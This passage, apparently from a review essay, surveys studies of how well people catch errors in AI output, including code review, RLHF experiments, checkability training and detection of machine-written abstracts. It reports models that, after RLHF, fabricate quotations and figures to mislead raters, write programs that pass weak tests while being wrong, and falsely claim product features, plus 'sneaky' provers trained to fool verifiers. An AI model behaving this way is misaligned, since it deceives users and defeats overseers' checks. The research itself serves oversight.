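How people used the model also seems to have mattered. In an unplanned analysis by Oertel and colleagues, participants who kept more of the model's code, and who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each change. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

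Oertel's participants found two thirds of the changes in about four minutes, even in unfamiliar code, while OpenAI's contractors found about a quarter of the hidden bugs in 50 minutes. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and programs. Oertel's participants also knew that each short method contained errors, and the errors were mechanical edits that nobody had tested for subtlety. The difficulty of the planted errors probably accounts for more of the gap than any difference between the reviewers.

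### What a label changes

Some companies require employees to check AI-generated code with extra care, which assumes that reviewers look at code differently when they know where it came from. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with an eye tracker and 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*.

Each participant reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each file. Comments in two of the files labelled certain passages as chatbot-generated. People had actually written all of the code, which the researchers took from versions of open-source projects that predate ChatGPT. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so the code itself could not explain any difference in their behaviour.

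Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, especially complicated ones. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short passages it made little difference. But participants' eyes moved in steps of about the same length whether or not the code had a label. Khojah and colleagues treat short steps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants took more time without being more thorough.

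That conclusion relies heavily on one measure, the length of participants' eye movements. Someone who reads a difficult function twice at normal pace has checked it more thoroughly, but that length would not change. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which they could not have done with a plain "AI-generated" label.

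Twenty participants said they applied the same standards to all of the code, while the other twelve changed theirs. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on errors of logic. Labelling code as AI-generated could therefore lead the most trusting reviewers to pay less attention to whether it is correct.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied preferences instead. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed responses from 79 of the students and all 14 professionals after excluding people who refused the use of their data or failed attention checks. Participants saw four real security flaws, each with two fixes, and chose which was better. Language models had written all of the fixes, but the researchers then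 told participants that a person had written one of each pair, and let them change their choices.

When participants were told that a model had written their chosen fix, they switched to the other one 17.2% of the time, compared with 6.5% when they were told that a person had written it. The difference appeared only among students (19.0% against 6.3%). Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way, but with so few decisions the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

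Iannone and colleagues had confirmed with tests and a manual review that every fix worked, so participants made no mistake by either switching or staying. The experiment shows that some students think less of code because a model wrote it, but not whether they would be better at rejecting a fix that failed.

Participants also said that presentation influenced their choices, with 86% giving a high rating to readability and 82% to the comments in the code. Comments can make code easier to check, but they can also make a bad fix look convincing, and an experiment with only correct fixes can't separate the two effects.

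A label can therefore change how long people look at code and which code they prefer, but we don't yet know whether it changes how many errors they find. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but chose not to score how many of the faults participants caught, and told participants so. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. That doesn't show that looking longer helps people find bugs, because noticing a bug is itself a reason to keep looking at it.

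### Bugs missed in pull-request review

In most software projects, programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it is merged into the shared code. These reviewers have real responsibilities and haven't been told that a bug is present, so their record should be more realistic than a laboratory result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used such records to test AI reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, and their comparison includes a figure for human reviewers.

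The researchers collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. In half, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before the merge. In the other half, somebody had reported the bug after the merge. The researchers traced each bug in this second half to the pull request that had last changed the lines the fix altered. They checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

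Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in this collection, while the best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% within its first five comments. The human figure is 50% because the researchers took half of the bugs from those that human reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed, so it does not measure the reviewers' skill.

The combined score for people and AI depends on the same choice. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the reviewers and the AI therefore caught the reviewers' 50% plus 64.2% of the other 50%, which is the 82.1% that Yang and colleagues report.

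The researchers report finding the two kinds of bug about equally often while building the collection (49.7% and 50.3%). This is closer to a field measurement, but it depends on filters that differed between the two sources. For example, a bug found after the merge counted only if somebody had described it in a written report and the researchers could trace it to a particular pull request.

Even with better filters, the collection would include only bugs that somebody eventually found. Suppose a project's pull requests contain 100 bugs. Reviewers catch 30, users report another 30 later, and nobody notices the remaining 40. The records show 60 bugs, of which reviewers caught half, but the true hit rate is 30%. Undiscovered bugs always raise the apparent hit rate, and nobody can tell from the records by how much.

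The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of bug. Relative to AI reviewers, people did better on maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later, and worse on severe bugs and reliability failures. Yang and colleagues suggest that people are good at keeping a project in order, while AI reviewers scrutinise code more tirelessly. But a severe bug that reviewers miss is likely to cause trouble and prompt a report, whereas a missed maintainability problem may never be reported. The records would then contain most of the severe bugs that reviewers missed but few of the maintainability problems, which would make people look worse at finding the former and better at finding the latter than they are.

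The collection covers code changes from 2015 to 2026, and programmers wrote many of them before AI assistants were available. It therefore shows more about how people review each other's code than about how they review a model's. The scoring also counts only matches with bugs already in the records, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a real bug that nobody has reported.

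## Timed verdicts on answers, and whether training makes errors harder to see

Reviewers who search code for bugs have to say what is wrong with it. People who rate a model's answers usually only approve or reject them, or pick the better of two, often within a few minutes.

In RLHF, these verdicts shape the reward model, which scores the language model's outputs, and nothing measures correctness directly. If raters tend to approve confident answers with plausible quotations, the reward model will probably score such answers higher. The language model can then raise its score by being right more often or by looking right more often, and looking right may be easier. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by having people judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

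### Miss rates before and after RLHF

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take about 15 minutes to read. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier human readers had voted for most often. A small language model, based on Meta's Llama 2, picked an answer and argued for it. Participants saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

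In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote Python solutions to difficult puzzles. Participants had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. OpenAI's contractors, by comparison, spent about 50 minutes on a code review.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork, gave them ten practice questions, and kept 35 after dropping those with very low accuracy, especially people who simply agreed with the model. To judge the programs, they started with 20 people and kept 10, all students with Python experience, after dropping those who cheated or wrote careless tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Students earned $9 for a correct verdict they were certain of and $1 for a wrong one. Ordinary raters, who may get no practice and no bonus for accuracy, would probably do worse.

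The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. They calculated miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the results. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built from human verdicts on this kind of question, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

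| Task and training reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rate rose by about 24 percentage points in both versions of the reading task and by 18 points for programs. RLHF also raised the overall share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 points, while the share that were correct barely changed.

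On the reading task, people caught between 53% and 59% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with RLHF, only slightly more than the half they would have caught by guessing between the two answers. After the training, they caught between 30% and 35%.

Greater leniency among readers can't fully explain the higher miss rate. About half of the model's answers were wrong, so a reader who approved everything would be wrong about half the time. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they approved wrong answers more often than correct ones.

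Error rates rose for most participants, not only a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two versions of the reading task (p = 0.003 in both) and for nine of the ten students, although the evidence is weaker with so few students (p = 0.049). Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and students spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so people did not try less hard.

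### How the wrong outputs got through

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented after RLHF was more convincing. One question asked what redirecting money towards open-access journals would do. The model wrongly answered that publishers would get more funds. Before RLHF, it argued vaguely that publishers would have more money to invest. After RLHF, it supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including figures in millions and billions of dollars. One reader agreed because of the statistics. But the figures described benefits to national economies, so even real ones would not have shown that publishers gain.

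The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards it was more likely to stick to its answer, and any mistakes in its logic were harder to see.

One programming problem was to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and each customer pays with a note of 25, 50 or 100. A correct program has to keep track of the notes in the till. Before RLHF, the model wrote a program with a line that could refer to customers ahead of the first person in the queue, and a student easily spotted the mistake. After RLHF, the model's program avoided that mistake but was still wrong. It kept a count and also checked what the previous one or two customers had paid with. It passed all five tests that a student wrote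 for it.

A simplified version of this shortcut shows how that can happen. Suppose a program gives change for a 100 only if the customer two places ahead paid with a 25. It correctly accepts the queue 25, 50, 25, 25, which contains no 100, and the queue 25, 25, 50, 100. But it wrongly rejects 25, 50, 25, 100, although the clerk could give the last customer the 50 and the 25 in the till. Someone who tried only the first two queues would not see the error.

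In another of Wen's examples, a wrong program passed all four tests a student wrote, and the student was 100% confident it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the official tests. If the student's tests had been drawn at random from the official ones, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing all four (0.268⁴), so the student's tests must have been much easier.

The training reward encouraged this. Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so they watched how their participants worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests, as a stand-in for human approval. The stand-in matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). This part of the training used no human feedback,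 so it is a simulation of RLHF.

The later programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more tangled branches. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels. These models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the rise in misses came mostly from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

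### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the experiment and found that the models lacked most of the information they needed. Their main objection is that in the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore score whether an argument sounded convincing, but not whether it was true.

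The language model also received little of the passage, because the training code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for about 86% to 88% of the questions. It answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it probably understood them well enough to judge.

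A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly and can improve only by arguing better. In Chandna's rerun of the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, which made it about 50% accurate. It then argued for the answer it had picked.

The critics found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that students found hard to read.

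Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (The training curves in their appendix start lower, at 36%, and reach 70%.)

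The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because raters with little time can't check a long article either. They also said that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to use them. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

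Their point about raters is reasonable, but a reward model with no passage is an extreme version of a hurried rater. Wen's participants had the passage and could check any claim that seemed doubtful. The paper also didn't make the choice clear. One appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's, so readers could easily have taken the omission for an abbreviation.

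Chandna and colleagues found faults in the training, which happened before anyone judged the outputs, and they did not repeat the human study. The miss rates of 65% and 70% are therefore still valid measurements of how often people approved those wrong answers. The claim that ordinary RLHF caused the increase is much weaker. The experiment shows that people approve more errors from a model that was rewarded for persuasion and had little chance of finding the right answer, but a model that can also raise its score by being right may behave differently.

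The critics' experiment doesn't show that such a model would be harmless, either. In one run they cut the text as in the original experiment but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so they concluded that the model was not exploiting the reward. This undermines their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result, because the result did not appear even with the text missing. Their conclusion also relies on a strict definition of exploitation, which requires accuracy to fall as the reward rises. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the model may well be getting more persuasive, and only human judges could show whether it is. Even in the fully repaired run, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody measured how often people would have approved them.

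### Approval before and after people see the consequences

Another human experiment, using a different kind of task, supports the general worry. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. A larger language model played the customers who gave these ratings.

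The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the assistants. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K television, but couldn't see the specifications and had to ask the assistant. Afterwards they rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Training feedback | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Buyers who returned the product |
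|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same first ratings, so immediate ratings alone would have shown no difference between them. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

These participants had no way to check what the assistant told them, so the experiment measures misplaced trust, and the 64% is not a miss rate. The experiment also compares two trained models and has no human results for the model before training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth on several other tests, but it used RLHF-trained models from Liang's experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

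The verdicts that go into RLHF may also be less considered than developers assume. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences so that they appeared to have chosen the text they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. The experiment didn't test whether people can find errors, and random mistakes alone would not teach a model to mislead anyone. But Wu found that corrupted preferences can be hard to detect later. When half of the preferences were corrupted, using the reward model to pick the best of several outputs worked no better than picking at random, even though its scores kept rising.

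### Training only for correct answers

If rewarding approval is risky, developers can instead reward correct answers wherever a computer can check them. The model then has no incentive to persuade or to be clear. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested how this affects people by training a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, with a reward based only on the final answer.

As the model became much better at the problems, it started to solve each one in several ways within a single solution. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was right.

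Kirchner and colleagues showed solutions from different stages of a model's training to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. After excluding four people who did no better than guessing, the researchers had 15,983 verdicts. The contractors judged the original model's solutions fairly reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

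Two features of the design probably exaggerate the decline. With a fixed time limit, contractors leave more of a longer solution unread, so some of the lost accuracy may come from length alone. The researchers also asked contractors to judge the whole solution, but counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. A contractor who rejected nonsensical reasoning that happened to end in the right number would have been marked wrong.

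The result is also hard to compare with Wen's. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy without separating misses from false alarms, so contractors may have become worse mainly by rejecting good solutions that they couldn't follow. Results from Wen's reading task give some support for this. Readers found the explanations from models trained on gold labels unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which Wen and colleagues counted as not approving. A fluent wrong answer, which can win a checker's approval, is more dangerous to someone relying on it than an illegible answer that makes the checker suspicious.

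### Legibility in newer reasoning models

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained this way whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To address this in the next version, DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, started training with more readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the model's development, reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance.

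Even the improved model, R1, writes reasoning that people find difficult. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each of 100 people one kind of text: R1's reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations produced by an algorithm. When people rated how well they could follow each step on a five-point scale, R1's reasoning scored 3.46 and the summaries 4.54. Yet training on R1's reasoning gave the best results for three of the four smaller models they tested.

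These ratings measure how clear the text seemed, and the raters did not have to find any errors. A summary may be easier to read because it leaves out the step where the reasoning went wrong, which would not make it easier to check for errors.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't always make reasoning worse. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure legibility, they removed the answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to a stronger model, once with the question and once without it. If the stronger model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to stand alone. By this measure, legibility fell on 17 of the 40 tasks.

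Legibility improved reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, the model did about as well when trained to answer without reasoning, so training did little to reward clear reasoning. Adding a direct reward for clear and useful reasoning solved the problem without reducing accuracy. But the checker was a language model, and reasoning that passes its check may still be hard for a person to judge in 45 seconds.

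### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written to satisfy a machine checker are also easier for people to check. Their method, checkability training, is a game between a large model that writes solutions (the prover) and a much smaller one that judges them (the verifier). They chose a small verifier because its limited ability seemed to make it a better substitute for a person.

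In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover to convince the verifier, instructing it to write either correct solutions (the "helpful" role) or incorrect ones (the "sneaky" role). The next round's verifier trains on examples from both roles, so it learns to reject the tricks that worked before.

The reward depends on V′, which is how much higher the verifier scores a solution than the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

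- If V′ is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive but the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A helpful prover therefore gets its lowest reward when it writes a convincing but wrong solution. As in RLHF, approval affects the reward, but here it raises the reward if the solution's answer matches the known one and lowers it if not.

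The contractors became faster and more accurate over the course of this training. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover had become much better at mathematics. The training involved no people, so the clarity that helped a small model also seems to have helped the contractors. The method worked with verifiers about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train them. With a verifier a tenth of that size, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

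Training the model to be clearer made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the loss may be larger than necessary, because they required the model to solve the problem and explain it in the same text.

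The evidence that sneaky solutions also became better at fooling people is much weaker. The abstract of Kirchner's paper states that human accuracy on them fell during training, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden a larger one. The pilot also included a version of the training that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Human accuracy did not change significantly across rounds in that version, but the same flaws make this result unreliable too.

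Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by training one model to solve the problems and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so training could teach it to make wrong answers convincing. To prevent this, Kim and Lee reversed its reward when the answer was wrong, so that more convincing rewrites scored lower.

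The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. A single model that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to Kirchner's answered 22.3% correctly. The translations became shorter and better organised as training went on, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could find the errors in them.

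## Scientists sorting machine-written abstracts from real ones

Scientists often decide whether to read a paper, cite it or accept it for a conference based on its abstract, a short summary of the research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several groups tested whether scientists could tell abstracts written by a model from those written by people. Scores ranged from 36% to 93% correct. Most of these experiments did not test whether scientists could find errors in the abstracts.

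### Invented results under real titles

In the best-known experiment, Catherine Gao, a physician at Northwestern University, and colleagues took 50 recent papers from five leading medical journals and asked ChatGPT to write an abstract from each paper's title and the journal's name. ChatGPT had no access to the studies, so it made up the data. Four members of the research team then each read 25 abstracts and judged which were real and which were generated.

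According to Northwestern University's *When ChatGPT writes scientific abstracts, can it fool study reviewers?*, the reviewers flagged 68% of the generated abstracts and 14% of the real ones. If a flag means "a machine wrote this", their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5, the difference between z(0.68) = 0.47 and z(0.14) = −1.08. They gave only about 50 verdicts on each kind of abstract, so similar reviewers might flag anywhere from 54% to 79% of generated abstracts.

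The reviewers knew that some abstracts were fake, which Gao says made them "very suspicious". Gao expects that people without a warning would do worse. Even with the warning, the reviewers flagged only about 41% of the abstracts as generated, when half were.

The reviewers described the abstracts they suspected as vague and formulaic, and some looked at details such as trial registration numbers. The invented patient numbers were little help because ChatGPT put tens of thousands of patients in a study of high blood pressure and far fewer in one of monkeypox, much as real researchers would. The headings were a better clue, since only 8 of the 50 generated abstracts used the headings the journal requires.

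Gao's task overlaps with error detection because the machine-written abstracts reported invented results. A reviewer who took one for real also accepted those results. But a reviewer who flagged an abstract for its vague prose may not have doubted any particular claim, and might also have flagged a vague account of a real trial.

In *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT make up 20 studies. 217 scientists who were already reviewing submissions to a conference on decision-making agreed to review an extra abstract, knowing that one of theirs would be machine-written. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the invented abstracts about four points more likely to be AI-generated than the real ones. They also rated the invented research almost three points lower for quality. They may have noticed weaknesses in the studies, or they may have marked an abstract down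 because they suspected a machine had written it.

### When the model has the whole paper

In other experiments, researchers gave the model the text of a paper without its abstract, so the generated abstract described a real study.

The highest score comes from Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*. They used ChatPDF, a tool based on GPT-3.5, to write abstracts for 30 papers in basic biology and psychiatry. Eight experienced researchers correctly identified the machine-written abstracts in 224 of 240 judgements, or 93%.

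The design probably made the task easier. The experts had read the full papers, and they seem to have chosen between the two versions of each abstract, since eight experts judging 60 abstracts separately would have given 480 verdicts, not 240. For such a choice, d′ is √2 × z(share correct), or about 2.1 here. The experts got all 80 judgements right for the *Nature* papers, whose abstracts have no subheadings. The generated versions of those abstracts averaged 143 words and the originals 208. The experts got 84% right when the abstracts had four subheadings, which gave the model a more detailed pattern to follow.

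Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, report a much lower score. They showed four abstracts each to 72 linguists from the editorial boards of leading journals. GPT-4 had written some of these by summarising an article section by section and then condensing the summaries. The linguists correctly identified 33.7% of the machine-written abstracts and 44.1% of the human-written ones, or 38.9% overall. The overall score can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because the linguists could also answer "not sure", which Casal and Kessler counted as wrong.

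Seven of the linguists explained their reasoning in interviews. They generally attributed good writing to people and faults to machines. Judgements based on how coherent an abstract was were right in 2 of 9 cases, and those based on how specific it was in 2 of 7. These samples are very small, but good writing is a poor sign of a human author when the model writes fluently.

Readers who know the technology can do just as badly. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people with machine-learning expertise to sort abstracts from that field into human-written, machine-written, and human-written but machine-edited. They were right in 35 of 98 judgements, about the one-third expected from guessing. They recognised only 3 of 33 fully machine-written abstracts. They suspected some machine involvement in 13 of those 33 abstracts, but also in 18 of the 32 written by people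 alone.

One participant attributed a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". Another took the missing results in a human-written abstract as a sign of AI. The machine-written abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so it did not take a leading model to fool these readers.

*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote abstracts for 15 urology studies. Eight urologists judged these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals. They flagged 49.3% of the machine-written abstracts and 37.6% of the human-written ones as machine-written, for a d′ of about 0.3. They flagged 40.0% of Claude's abstracts, close to the rate for the human-written ones.

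Hack and colleagues report that the urologists correctly identified human abstracts significantly more often than AI ones (62.4% against 49.3%). The gap could come entirely from a tendency to answer "human". Someone who can't tell the difference but answers "human" 60% of the time would correctly label about 60% of the human abstracts and 40% of the machine-written ones. The urologists were also no more accurate when they felt confident, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

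This experiment gives the clearest evidence that the choice of model matters, because the studies, instructions and readers were the same for all three models. The urologists flagged 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts, significantly more than Claude's. The other experiments differ in several ways, so it is harder to say why their results vary. A model given only a title or topic has to be vague or make things up, which probably helped the reviewers in Gao's and Shcherbiak's experiments. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their older model struggled with specialised biology and so produced shallow abstracts that were easy to recognise.

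### Readers who often write with chatbots

Practice with a chatbot's prose can make people much better at recognizing it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked participants to sort newspaper and magazine-style articles, half of them machine-written. Four people who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used chatbots for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which a model had reworded to avoid detection.

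Nobody had trained the five or told them which answers were right. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. The less experienced readers thought models made more grammatical mistakes and treated any fancy word as a sign of machine writing.

Russell and colleagues formed this group by noticing one person's near-perfect score and then recruiting four others with similar backgrounds. The group kept doing well on new articles, so the first score was not just luck. But one of the five flagged only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none of those the model had written in a deliberately human style. A reader's skill with one model may therefore not carry over to the next.

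The researchers make no claim about scientific papers. Akpinar's participants had all used language models, and many knew a lot about them, but understanding a model is different from regularly editing its prose. Abstracts are also short, and scientists write them to a formula, so they probably contain fewer clues than an article of several hundred words.

### Chatbot replies to medical questions

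*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 49 healthcare professionals identified 73% of GPT-3.5's replies, slightly better than the 68% in Gao's experiment. But they also mistook half of the doctors' replies for a machine's, so their d′ was only about 0.6.

In another experiment in the review, 392 members of the public correctly identified about 65% of each kind of reply, for a d′ of about 0.8. The professionals identified more of the machine's replies, but apparently because they were more inclined to label any reply machine-written.

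| Experiment | Readers | Machine-written texts flagged | Human-written texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent users of chatbots for writing | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Gao's team | 4 medical researchers | 68% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Review by Hu and colleagues | 392 members of the public | 65% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Review by Hu and colleagues | 49 healthcare professionals | 73% | 50% | 0.6 |
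| Hack and colleagues | 8 urologists | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people who did not use chatbots for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 70 questions about medicines that healthcare professionals had sent to a German hospital's advice service. Three doctors saw each question with both the service's answer and ChatGPT's, and identified ChatGPT's in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Seeing the answers together probably helped, since ChatGPT's had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the service's.

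### Recognising the machine without agreeing on its mistakes

The same three doctors also judged whether each answer contained a factual error. Of the chatbot's 70 answers, the doctor with one year of experience reported errors in 32, the one with four years of experience reported them in 23, and a specialist with 23 years of experience reported them in 39. The doctors agreed almost perfectly about who had written the answers, but Krichevsky and colleagues rate their agreement about errors as insufficient.

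The answers had no gold labels for errors, so the share of errors each doctor caught is unknown. But the specialist reported errors in 16 more answers than the doctor with four years' experience, so they disagreed about at least 16 of the 70, and one of them was wrong each time. If all 39 answers the specialist flagged did contain errors, the other doctor caught at most 59% of them. The doctors may have disagreed partly over what counts as an error, because they sometimes counted a missing fact as one.

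Knowing which answer came from the chatbot may also have led them to examine it more critically. Some of the chatbot's mistakes had nothing to do with style, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller in one answer. A reader needs to know the drug to catch that mistake, however good they are at recognising a chatbot's prose.

Authorship is a poor guide to accuracy in abstracts too. Three of the 30 abstracts that ChatPDF wrote for Cheng and colleagues had wrong conclusions. A reader who recognised and rejected every machine-written abstract would have caught all three but also thrown out 27 with correct conclusions. The experts checked the conclusions only after learning which abstracts ChatPDF had written, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the three errors they would have noticed unprompted.

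Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on psychiatric papers in which 6 of 20 machine-written conclusions were wrong, but reviewers identified only 78% of the abstracts. The abstracts with more mistakes were therefore harder to recognise as machine-written. With so few abstracts, the difference in error rates could be due to chance, but there is no sign that being able to recognise machine-written text means being able to find its mistakes.

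Hack and colleagues told their models to use only the findings in the source text, so the urologists may have misjudged who or what wrote the abstracts without accepting any false results.

### Choosing between a real and a false result

Experiments in which scientists look for a false claim in a machine-written abstract seem to be rare. The closest is BrainBench, a test that Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. It pairs abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with altered versions that report a different result but keep the same background and methods. An altered version might turn a decrease into an increase or swap the roles of two brain regions. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions and GPT-4 wrote 100.

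The researchers showed both versions to neuroscience experts and asked which contained the real result. The 171 experts who passed the screening checks were right 63.4% of the time on the human-made alterations, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.2% among answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the topic. Luo and colleagues report similar results for GPT-4's alterations.

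A score of 63.4% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. If experts with that d′ judged abstracts one at a time, with no bias toward either answer, they would flag about 60% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones.

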